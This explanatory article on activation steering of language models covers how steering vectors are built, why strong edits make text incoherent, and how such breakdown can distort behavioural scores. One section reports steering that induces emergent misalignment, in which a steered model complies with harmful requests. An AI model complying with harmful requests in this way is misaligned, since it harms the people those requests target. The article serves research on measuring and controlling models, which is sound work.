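# Telling loss of coherence apart from behavioural change when steering language models

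## How steering works and how it can mislead a measurement

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it generates text, making it more polite, for example, or more likely to refuse. Researchers use steering both to control models and to study them, since a vector that reliably changes a behaviour looks like evidence about how the model represents that behaviour.

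A strong edit can also make the text incoherent. Incoherent text still gets a score on whatever scale the study uses, and that score can rise, fall or stay the same for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A change in the score alone therefore does not show whether the behaviour changed or the text became less coherent. Most of the relevant experiments use small open models of a few billion parameters, because steering requires access to a model's internals, and their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

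### Tokens, layers and the added vector

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding unlikely tokens.

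A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account. *Talking Heads* documents how some layers in two language models write a feature into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read it.

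Everything downstream reads from the stream, so adding to it is an easy way to interfere. If h is the activation at some layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v is a direction chosen to push behaviour one way, and the steering strength α is the number that multiplies it. A negative α pushes the opposite way, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a vector of length one, added at layer 40 and at every token position, with greedy decoding, so that any difference between two outputs comes from α. Other studies add the vector at a single position or at several layers.

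The value of α alone means little outside its own experiment. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, but one setting needed proportionally larger values because the activations at the chosen layer were much longer than elsewhere. Relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the usual length of the activation at that layer, is easier to compare across experiments. A vector of length 10 has a relative strength of 0.1 when added to an activation of length 100, but 1 when added to an activation of length 10, which is a much stronger edit.

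Researchers get v in three main ways:

- They run the model on texts that show the behaviour and on contrasting texts that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.
- They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations, and use the classifier's weights as the direction.
- They take a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and use the vector that belongs to that item.

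The difference of averages is the common choice. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the method grew from using a single pair of contrasting prompts to using many pairs. The best-known demonstration of steering with sparse autoencoders is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, in which turning up one feature made Claude 3 Sonnet's replies dwell on the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had extracted the features from that model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Opinions differ on whether such features steer more cleanly. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds its direction from a handful of them, which is expected to bring in fewer unrelated attributes than a difference of averages. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* finds no clear advantage to using such features in comparable settings.

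However steering vectors are computed, researchers usually search through several candidates for the one to use. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes computing a candidate vector for each layer and token position and then choosing among them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tries the vectors of several autoencoder features and keeps the one that performs best. If the measure used to choose does not distinguish incoherent text from changed behaviour, the search may select the vector that makes the text least coherent.

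### Degeneration is older than steering

Coherent text is readable, has parts that fit together and responds to the prompt. Fluency is narrower and requires only well-formed sentences. Degeneration is the collapse of generated text into loops, fragments, near-empty answers or nonsense. Unsteered models also degenerate in all these ways.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens under each of several decoding rules. They counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66 per cent of continuations ended this way, compared with 0.28 per cent of human texts. Sampling from the full distribution avoided the loops but produced gibberish. Beam search, which tracks multiple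 candidate texts and returns the most probable, looped with a moderate number of candidates and tended to stop immediately with a very large number. The same unsteered model thus produced loops, gibberish and near-empty text under different decoding rules.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. It draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the loop rate dropped to 0.36 per cent. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later provided some theory for why discarding unlikely tokens works. They showed that doing so can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

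The cause of looping is less settled. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that it lies partly in human language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so don't write the most probable text. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attributed looping mainly to the training objective. In their model's greedy continuations, 43 per cent of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. They also had the model predict single tokens after human-written passages, so that it could not build on its own earlier mistakes. Its predictions had still already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the true next tokens.

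Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, tracked repetition in a small GPT-2 during training. The model learned to copy before it learned much else, and early on it predicted a repeated token at about 90 per cent of positions. In a separate test, about 60 per cent of the texts that such a model generated with greedy decoding fell into loops.

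These percentages come from small, old models and do not carry over to current ones. But they do mean that the α = 0 run can contain broken texts, so a study needs to count them there too. Greedy decoding is attractive in steering work because it removes chance, but it was also the setting in which GPT-2 looped most. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next repetition more probable. They studied unsteered models, but if steered models behave the same way, an edit would only need to cause the first few repeats for the loop to continue.

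### A score that falls for the wrong reason

In an invented example, a model plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Unsteered, the model cooperates in 80 rounds. A researcher then adds a "less cooperative" vector at high strength and runs another 100 rounds. This time, 60 replies are nonsense. The parser, the program that turns each reply into a move, records them as defections because they don't contain the word "cooperate". Of the 40 readable replies, 32 cooperate, the same 80% rate as without steering.

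The behavioural score is the number a study uses to say how far an output shows the behaviour. Here it is the share of rounds with cooperation, and it has dropped from 80 per cent to 32, as the researcher hoped. But the model still cooperates in 80 per cent of its readable replies. The score fell because the model mostly stopped answering, so its disposition to cooperate may not have changed.

The parser error in this story has also occurred in practice, without any steering. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their own earlier release, in which seven models had played strategic games with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. Some reasoning models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the software recorded empty replies as defections, which accounted for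 1,498 of the 1,920 moves attributed to Kimi K2, a Moonshot model. Pooled over all the models, the recorded cooperation rate fell to 0.76 as the game went on, although it stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 among valid replies.

The same audit shows that the error can make a model look better than it is. In an auction game, the default for an unusable reply happened to be the bid that game theory recommends. Kimi K2 failed to give a usable reply in 88.8 per cent of its auction records, and so looked like a nearly perfect bidder. Whether a breakdown raises or lowers a score depends on how the scoring software handles unusable replies. A program that searched for refusal phrases would find none in nonsense, and would report that the model was fully compliant.

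A *targeted effect* is a change in the behavioural score that appears in coherent text and depends on the direction steered. A *breakdown effect* is a change in the score that arises because the text has degenerated. If any vector of the same length would move the score of coherent text equally far, the change is not a targeted effect, because it does not depend on the direction.

Steering can change a model's behaviour and reduce its coherence in the same experiment. If only 20 of the 40 readable replies in the invented game had been cooperative, cooperation among readable replies would have fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, which may well be a targeted effect. The recorded score would combine this change with the loss of coherence, falling to 20 per cent because the 60 broken replies count as non-cooperative.

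Steering can change a model's decisions in games as well as its wording. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $100 to hand over to another. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that an altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55, and that altruism ratings from a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) also rose. The paper also notes that any such intervention moves a model away from the distribution it was trained on, so some damage should be expected alongside the intended change.

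A harder case comes from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, who steered Llama-3-8B along a "cooperation" direction in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their score does not come from written replies. It compares the probabilities of the two action words at the moment of decision and ignores every other token. They also printed short greedy continuations from the same runs:

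| Steering strength α | Probability of cooperating | Text the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.042 | one non-Latin token, eight times |
| −5 | 0.005 | readable |
| 0 | 0.376 | readable |
| +10 | 0.818 | degraded |
| +40 | 0.953 | one non-Latin token, eight times |

At −5 the score changes and the text stays coherent, as a targeted effect should look. At the two extremes the text breaks down in the same way, yet one run scores as a near-certain defector and the other as a near-certain cooperator. The invented parser would have classified both as defectors. Since the score still follows the sign of the steering, degeneration can hardly be its only cause, but the score no longer describes anything the model would do in a game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat these runs as stress tests of the measure, not as usable settings, which seems right.

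### What a coherent change leaves open

A steering vector may not represent the concept in its label, even if the text stays readable and the score changes only when steering along the chosen direction. Uncooperative replies, for example, are probably also curter and more hostile than cooperative ones, and a vector computed as the difference between the two sets' average activations includes all of these differences. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) states the problem formally: unless the method meets stricter conditions, each learned steering vector can alter every concept involved, and separating the concepts requires pairs of examples that differ in only one.

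Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector, even in principle. When a steering vector v is added with a small strength α, the model's output changes by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to the activation. If J sends a nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

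They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as politeness and formality. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v shifted the trait scores by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is conventionally considered negligible. The experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra, which itself covers only small edits. The added vectors had length one, while v was a raw difference of averages that may be many times longer, so adding them may have changed v only slightly. In another test, two vectors at an angle of about 123 degrees gave similar sentiment scores, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed sentiment much.

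The cooperation vector of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos shows that a vector's label can be imprecise. When they repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the new vectors agreed closely with one another but were almost perpendicular to the original, though both directions changed the score when applied strongly enough. They then set the component along each direction to a fixed value at one position in one layer. The original direction raised the probability of cooperating to 0.925, while with the new direction it never exceeded 0.51.

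They also applied the original vector, unchanged, to the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting the stag together but either can settle for a hare alone. Increasing "cooperation" moved play towards the hare, which is odd because hunting the stag is the cooperative choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos still count this as transfer, since the vector gave graded control in a game with different action words.

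## Theory: why a large enough edit can break text whatever its direction

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered Llama-3-8B in opposite directions, and their strongest edit in each direction made the model repeat a single token. Opposite edits can fail in the same way because a model rescales its internal state before each layer processes it. This explanation hardly depends on what the steering vector represents.

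### How an edit crowds out the original state

Let h be the activation at one token position and e = αv the vector that steering adds. Suppose e is perpendicular to h and r times as long, so r is the relative strength. By Pythagoras' theorem, h + e is √(1 + r²) times as long as h, and the cosine of the angle between h + e and h is 1/√(1 + r²). A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

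Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In the standard design, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau set it out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the model normalises the state before both steps, which means that it rescales the vector to a standard length. Apart from some fixed learned weights, the next step therefore receives

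(h + e) / |h + e| = ĥ / √(1 + r²) + r ê / √(1 + r²)

where ĥ and ê are h and e scaled to length one. The original content reaches the next step multiplied by 1/√(1 + r²), whatever e means.

| Relative strength r | Length of edited state (h = 1) | Weight of original content | Weight of edit | Cosine between two unrelated tokens after the same edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
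| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The last column shows the effect of adding the same edit to two tokens whose states were perpendicular and equally long. At r = 10, the next step gets almost the same input from every token, so that input barely distinguishes one word of the prompt from another.

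Real steering vectors are not exactly perpendicular to h. If c is the cosine between v and h, the edited state is √(1 + 2rc + r²) times as long as h, and its cosine with h is (1 + rc)/√(1 + 2rc + r²). At r = 1, that cosine is 0.81 when c = 0.3 and 0.59 when c = −0.3. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to h, so a random edit may turn the state by a different angle than a steering vector of the same length.

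Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without bound, the logits (the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities) approach values that depend only on v, not on the prompt or the preceding text. In that limit, greedy decoding picks the same token at every step, and sampling draws each token independently from one fixed distribution. The repeated tokens from Llama-3-8B look like the greedy case.

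The proof covers only positions where the steering vector is added, so it does not apply to a model steered at a single prompt token. Some older designs, such as GPT-2, also have a harmless direction. Their normalisation first subtracts the average of the activation vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate changes nothing at any strength.

The direction still determines which tokens remain probable. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter", and those under a "math" vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Text made of such words would be incoherent but on topic, so a judge model that checks only for the concept could well find it. In experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the judged presence of a concept mostly rose with α and then levelled off. It did not follow this pattern in some settings where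 punctuation became the most probable token.

### What later layers can undo

The proof depends on a limit to how much later layers can add. Each layer takes a normalised state as input, so the length of its output is bounded however long the state becomes. Suppose a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the state and 0.3 times as long as the unedited h. This turns an unedited state by about 17 degrees, a state lengthened by an edit with r = 2 by under 8 degrees, and one lengthened by an edit with r = 10 by under 2 degrees.

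Later layers correct some edits. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) compares steered and unsteered runs layer by layer after injecting a vector. The cosine similarity between the two states returned towards 1, and the component along the injected vector decayed exponentially. Ordinary growth of the residual stream would reduce that component's share of the state but not its size, so the later layers must have written in the opposite direction to the injected vector. This is compatible with the limit result, because a bounded correction can cancel a small edit but not a large enough one.

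### Angle carries the concept, length affects stability

Since normalisation removes length before each step, one would expect a model to encode concepts in the direction of its activations. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from three inputs: the activations, the activations scaled to length one, and the length alone. Scaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every combination of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length were 45 to 58 per cent accurate, close to guessing.

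The length of the state also affected stability. In a second experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each state until its cosine with the steering vector reached a target, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on human-written Wikipedia passages. The table gives mean perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered value. Its second column gives, for each target, the relative strength of a perpendicular edit that would produce the same direction.

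| Target cosine with steering vector | Equivalent r | Perplexity, length × 0.9 | Original length | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At the highest target, making the state 20 per cent longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while the behavioural scores varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the lengths. The model was still badly damaged, with perplexity 83.5 times that of the unsteered model. The best length was also the longest tested, so the optimum may be longer. All these results come from one layer per model, three-quarters of the way up.

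A longer state helps even though later layers have more trouble correcting it. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length gives a token capacity to hold other information alongside the concept. A simpler explanation is that a longer state dilutes the errors later layers add as well as their corrections. The next step normalises its input, so the scaling factor changes only how much the step's output counts when the model adds it back, and a layer that reads a distorted state probably writes something distorted too. Rotation at constant length also shrinks the original content, to 0.71 of its size at the highest target, whereas plain addition leaves it at full size. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it does show that text can break down even when the edit preserves length.

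At the original length, the average gain in the four behavioural scores over the unsteered model was 6.7 points at a target of 0.5 and still 3.5 points at 0.7, where perplexity had risen about 150-fold. One of these scores was the share of generated text that a classifier rated non-toxic. Nonsense is seldom toxic, so part of the remaining gain could come from the loss of coherence.

### How damage builds up as the text grows

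The calculations so far treat each token separately, but the edited states of earlier tokens also affect later ones through attention. For every token and layer, the model stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how the model fills this cache from the prompt, then at each step adds the new token's key and value and reads the whole cache. Attention compares the current token's query vector with every key and adds a weighted average of the values to the state, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query better.

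Steering at every position affects both keys and values. Just above the edited layer, each key is a linear function of a normalised state, so all the keys contain the same component from e. That component raises every match equally and cancels out when the model turns matches into weights, apart from effects of word order. The useful part of the match compares the original content of the current token with that of an earlier one. It shrinks by a factor of 1 + r², falling to a half at r = 1 and a fifth at r = 2, which makes it harder for attention to pick out the relevant words. The values also share a component from e. Averaging does not reduce it, so each new token receives the edit from earlier tokens in addition to its own.

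*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that this accumulation across layers and steps turns small changes into "oversteering", and proposes editing the cache just once, after the prompt. The argument supports a rival method, but the mechanism is plausible. When the edit is at a single layer, however, the layers below it still compute from unedited states, so steering affects them only through the words the model has already written.

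Those words can cause further damage by setting off the self-reinforcing repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this effect in eleven unsteered open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fed each model passages repeated up to 200 times and computed the probability of every token in the next copy. These probabilities rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, a typical token had a probability of about 0.9975 in the least affected model and closer to 1 in the others.

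The probability that a loop repeats once more is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the decoding rule can raise that product to exactly one. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 discards every alternative once the loop token reaches a probability of 0.9. Under this rule, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages, depending on the model, could not leave the loop during the last ten repetitions. Nucleus sampling kept GPT-2 out of most loops, but it can also keep a model in a loop it has entered. Greedy decoding does so more easily, since the loop token only has to be the most probable one.

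Sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, but the output may reach its length limit first. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and lists at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature divides the logits, so a low value favours the most probable tokens. Without truncation, 53 of 360 outputs still looped until the length limit.

An edit that favours the same few tokens in every context could easily produce the first repeats. After that, the two mechanisms may work against each other. Researchers usually attribute this kind of copying to induction heads, parts of the attention step that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Copying needs precise attention, which a very strong edit weakens. Moderate edits might therefore produce repeated phrases and extreme edits a single repeated token, but this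 is a conjecture, since Chen and Wang did not steer any models.

### Does the output ignore most of an edit?

Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about equivalent steering vectors seems to imply instead that large random edits might be mostly harmless. It relies on inert directions, which the sensitivity matrix J sends to zero. They report that these directions make up 86 to 94 per cent of the activation space in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all dimensions on average, so if their estimate is right, 86 to 94 per cent of a random edit's squared length falls in directions that do not affect the output.

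Venkatesh and Kurapath based the estimate on activations from 200 prompts, not on J. They counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably, finding 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. They treated the rest as inert but acknowledge that they did not verify this step directly. Pushing the activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still change the output a great deal. The sample size also limits the count. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 of them can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look inert whatever the model did. The reported percentages also appear to be wrong, because they match the counts divided by 1,000. Dividing by the models' actual dimensions gives about 98.5 per cent inert for Llama and 93 to 94 per cent for Qwen.

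A direct test in the same paper suggests that such edits affect the output substantially. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added to v a perpendicular vector of the same length, the logits moved 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as v alone had moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that this shift is only 0.47 to 0.73 of the distance between the logits under v and those under a random vector. But that distance reflects both removing the effect of v and adding the effect of the random vector. If both vectors moved the logits equally far in unrelated directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, which is roughly the ratio for Qwen.

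Even a truly inert direction would become harmful at a large enough strength. The argument is linear and holds only for small α. When r is small, normalisation multiplies the original content by about 1 − r²/2. This factor has no linear term in r, so J does not capture the shrinkage. The original content shrinks by half a per cent at r = 0.1, but by 55 per cent at r = 2.

An edit that no layer uses or corrects, and that does not itself favour any token, still lengthens the state before the final normalisation, which then divides every logit by √(1 + r²). This is equivalent to multiplying the temperature by the same factor, so at r = 2 a temperature of 1 becomes about 2.2. Sampled text would become much more erratic, but greedy decoding would choose the same tokens. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave larger edits to future work, so this objection applies only to extending their result to those edits.

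Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is also insensitive to very small edits. They analysed a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Its loss is already at a minimum, so a small edit raises it only in proportion to α². On real models, they measured a loss that curved upwards on both sides of α = 0 and flattened out at large strengths, where the output no longer depended on the input. A test confined to very small edits could therefore miss almost all of the damage.

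A trained network's output also changes unevenly as an edit grows. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes affect it a lot. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Measuring the effect of small edits within one region therefore does little to predict the effect of an edit large enough to leave it.

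### What "regardless of content" can mean

The limit result shows that almost any direction, added strongly enough wherever the model predicts a token, makes the output independent of the prompt. A reply that does not depend on the prompt cannot be a coherent response to it, so the result supports the claim that strong enough steering breaks text in almost any direction. It does not imply that edits of equal length do equal damage in all directions.

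In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer towards various directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect and larger ones had much more, but the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. Directions that encode concepts such as gender or wealth produced larger responses than random ones. The researchers measured internal states and token probabilities, not the coherence of text, so the results do not directly show which edit would garble a reply first.

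Random directions can be more or less damaging than other directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding that replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities more than a random error of the same length did.

The effect of a given α also depends on the layer and the prompt. The residual stream grows longer with depth, so the same α is a weaker edit at a later layer, and fewer layers remain to act on it. Even within one layer, activations differ in length from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the length at the last prompt token typically varied by 6 to 9 per cent around its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but by 53 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. A fixed α in Gemma is therefore a much stronger edit for some tokens than for others. In the simplified model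 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a given token becomes most probable also depends on the context.

The geometry contains no threshold, so only measurement can show where perplexity rises steeply for a particular vector and model. In the rotation experiment, raising the target from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the weight of the original content from 0.95 to 0.71 if the state starts out perpendicular to the steering vector. Over the same range, mean perplexity rose from 1.7 to 152 times its unsteered value, a far steeper change than the formula predicts.

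## Strength sweeps: what happens as the edit grows

A strength sweep measures how strong a particular edit can get before it starts to damage text. The researcher fixes the vector, the layers, the prompts and the decoding rule, repeats the run at several values of the strength α, and plots the behavioural score and a coherence score against α. A good sweep covers both positive and negative values, and includes α = 0 because unsteered models sometimes produce incoherent text too.

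Some studies combine the two scores and report the share of outputs that are coherent and also show the behaviour. That share is a product:

share coherent and showing the behaviour = (share coherent) × (share of coherent outputs that show the behaviour)

The first factor falls as the text degenerates, and the second depends on what the model does while its output is still coherent. Either can lower the product, so a reader needs to see at least one of them separately.

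### A misalignment score that rises and then falls

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, ran such a sweep on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that is larger than most in steering research but small next to the largest commercial systems. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on programming answers with security flaws. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They then computed the steering vectors by averaging the differences between the copy's activations and the original's on identical prompts.

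Cao and colleagues added these vectors to the first 16 of the original model's 64 layers and gave the model 313 harmful requests at each of five strengths. A judge model rated each output's coherence from 0 to 100. An output counted as misaligned if it complied with the request in a harmful way and its coherence score was above 50.

| Strength α | Coherent outputs (of 313) | Coherent and harmful | Share of all outputs | Share of coherent outputs |
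|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | at least 27 | 27 | 8.6% | at least 8.6% |
| 2.5 | at least 117 | 117 | 37.4% | at least 37.4% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 4 |

The misalignment score, in the fourth column, is close to zero at both ends of the sweep. At strength 1, every output was coherent, with a mean coherence score of 94.05, and only one counted as harmful compliance. At strength 5, the score was zero because the model had almost stopped producing answers. Mean coherence was 4.30, and only four outputs passed the coherence threshold. Cao and colleagues warn against reading this as a return to safe behaviour. They describe the broken outputs as repeated formatting markers or near-empty text, not refusals.

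Four coherent replies are weak evidence of how the model tends to behave. If half of its coherent replies at strength 5 were harmful, a sample of four would still contain no harmful ones about 6 per cent of the time.

The drop in the misalignment score from strength 2.5 to 3 is just as easy to misread. The score fell by about two-thirds, yet nearly two in three coherent outputs at strength 3 were harmful. Whether that share was higher or lower than at 2.5 depends on how many outputs were coherent at 2.5, which Cao and colleagues show only in a plot. If at least 185 were, the harmful share of coherent outputs rose while the misalignment score fell.

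The 63 coherent outputs at strength 3 are not a random sample of the 313, either. They may come from the requests on which the edit did the least damage, and the model may have been unusually willing or unwilling to grant those requests. The 63.5 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how the model would have answered the other 250 if its text had stayed coherent.

A model can also score zero for misalignment while its text stays coherent. In a separate test at layers 22 to 25, Cao and colleagues used vectors from a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code. At strength 3, all 313 outputs were coherent and none was harmful, whereas the insecure-code vectors gave a misalignment score of 23.3 per cent at the same layers and strength. This suggests that the vector's direction matters, but they did not match the vectors' lengths, so the secure-code edit may have been weaker.

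Single points in these results may also be noisy. A comparison of layers elsewhere in the paper gives 33.6 per cent instead of 23.3 for what looks like the same insecure-code setting. This ten-point gap is large, but much smaller than the 25-point drop between strengths 2.5 and 3.

### Two kinds of collapse

A low coherence score does not show how the text failed. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (ICML 2026) examines open-ended text from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steered with a difference of averages, a method usually called contrastive activation addition. It divides the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and gives a quantitative criterion for each. Across seven behaviours relevant to alignment, it finds that collapse can set in abruptly. Vulnerability differs between behaviours and between the two steering directions for the same behaviour,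 so strength alone does not determine when the text breaks.

*Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers models that operate a computer through typed commands, defines criteria for the two types. Its judge model flags repetition when the same sentence or phrase appears at least three times with at most minor changes. It flags truncation when an output stops mid-sentence and no later step contains a complete one. It does not flag contradiction or other incoherence. These narrow rules make the judge's decisions easier to check, but a model that answers the wrong question in good English still passes.

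If coherence collapses abruptly, a sweep of five strengths may also go straight from coherent to incoherent text and miss the range in between, where the behaviour might have changed while the text stayed coherent. Testing more strengths around the first drop in coherence would take little extra work.

### Asymmetry between the two directions

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measured the asymmetry more fully. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. Each condition had 200 test prompts and five runs, and a judge model scored every reply for both the trait and coherence. Coherence fell in both directions, but at smaller strengths and more steeply when the vector amplified the trait. This held for all six personas in both models.

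Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to how unusual the target is. Suppressing a persona moves the model towards its ordinary neutral style, while amplifying one moves it towards text it seldom writes. This is plausible, but the way they scored coherence may account for some of the gap. The judge marked replies down for hallucinations and confusion, so a vector that makes the model invent facts, as intended, also lowers the coherence score. This objection is strongest for the hallucinating persona and much weaker for the passionate one.

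Suppressing a trait can do more damage than amplifying it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B for and against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, while testing several safeguards on the model's memory. When sycophancy was amplified at a strength of +6, 17.6 to 25.6 per cent of outputs were degenerate, depending on the safeguard. When it was suppressed at −6, 25.2 to 57.2 per cent were. Izawa and colleagues also tested sycophancy in the same model family, but the two studies used different prompts and counted damage differently, so their results need not conflict. Neither study supports a general rule about which direction does more damage.

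*Model vs. User* (2026) steered models between pairs of competing values in long conversations, and its results give the same impression. For universalism against power, repetition in Qwen's replies rose only when the vector pointed towards power. For self-direction against security, repetition jumped from 0.09 to about 0.7 when the model was steered one way and stayed at its baseline the other way.

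Another possible explanation is geometric. Adding a steering vector and subtracting it turn the model's activations by different angles, unless the vector is perpendicular to them. If the activations already lean slightly away from "evil", adding the evil vector would turn them further than subtracting it would. None of these studies reports the measurement that would test this, though it would require only the activations they already had.

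### Models differ in how much they tolerate

In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, fewer than 20 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were degenerate at steering strengths from −2.5 to +2.5, but the model failed completely at +20 and above. Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range of the four models, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable over a wider one. Moderate suppression hardly reduced sycophancy. Llama's lowest sycophancy score among non-degenerate outputs was within the margin of error of its unsteered score, so no strength in the stable range was clearly better than not steering.

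Usable ranges can be small elsewhere too. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that the best strength for a sparse-autoencoder feature is about half the length of a typical activation.

Larger models seem to stay coherent at higher steering strengths. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and found the larger ones consistently more coherent at strengths that badly damaged the smaller ones. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) also reports that larger models resist steering damage better. Braun and colleagues suggest that extra layers absorb the edit. However, the same multiplier may be a smaller relative strength in a larger model, which could explain some of the difference.

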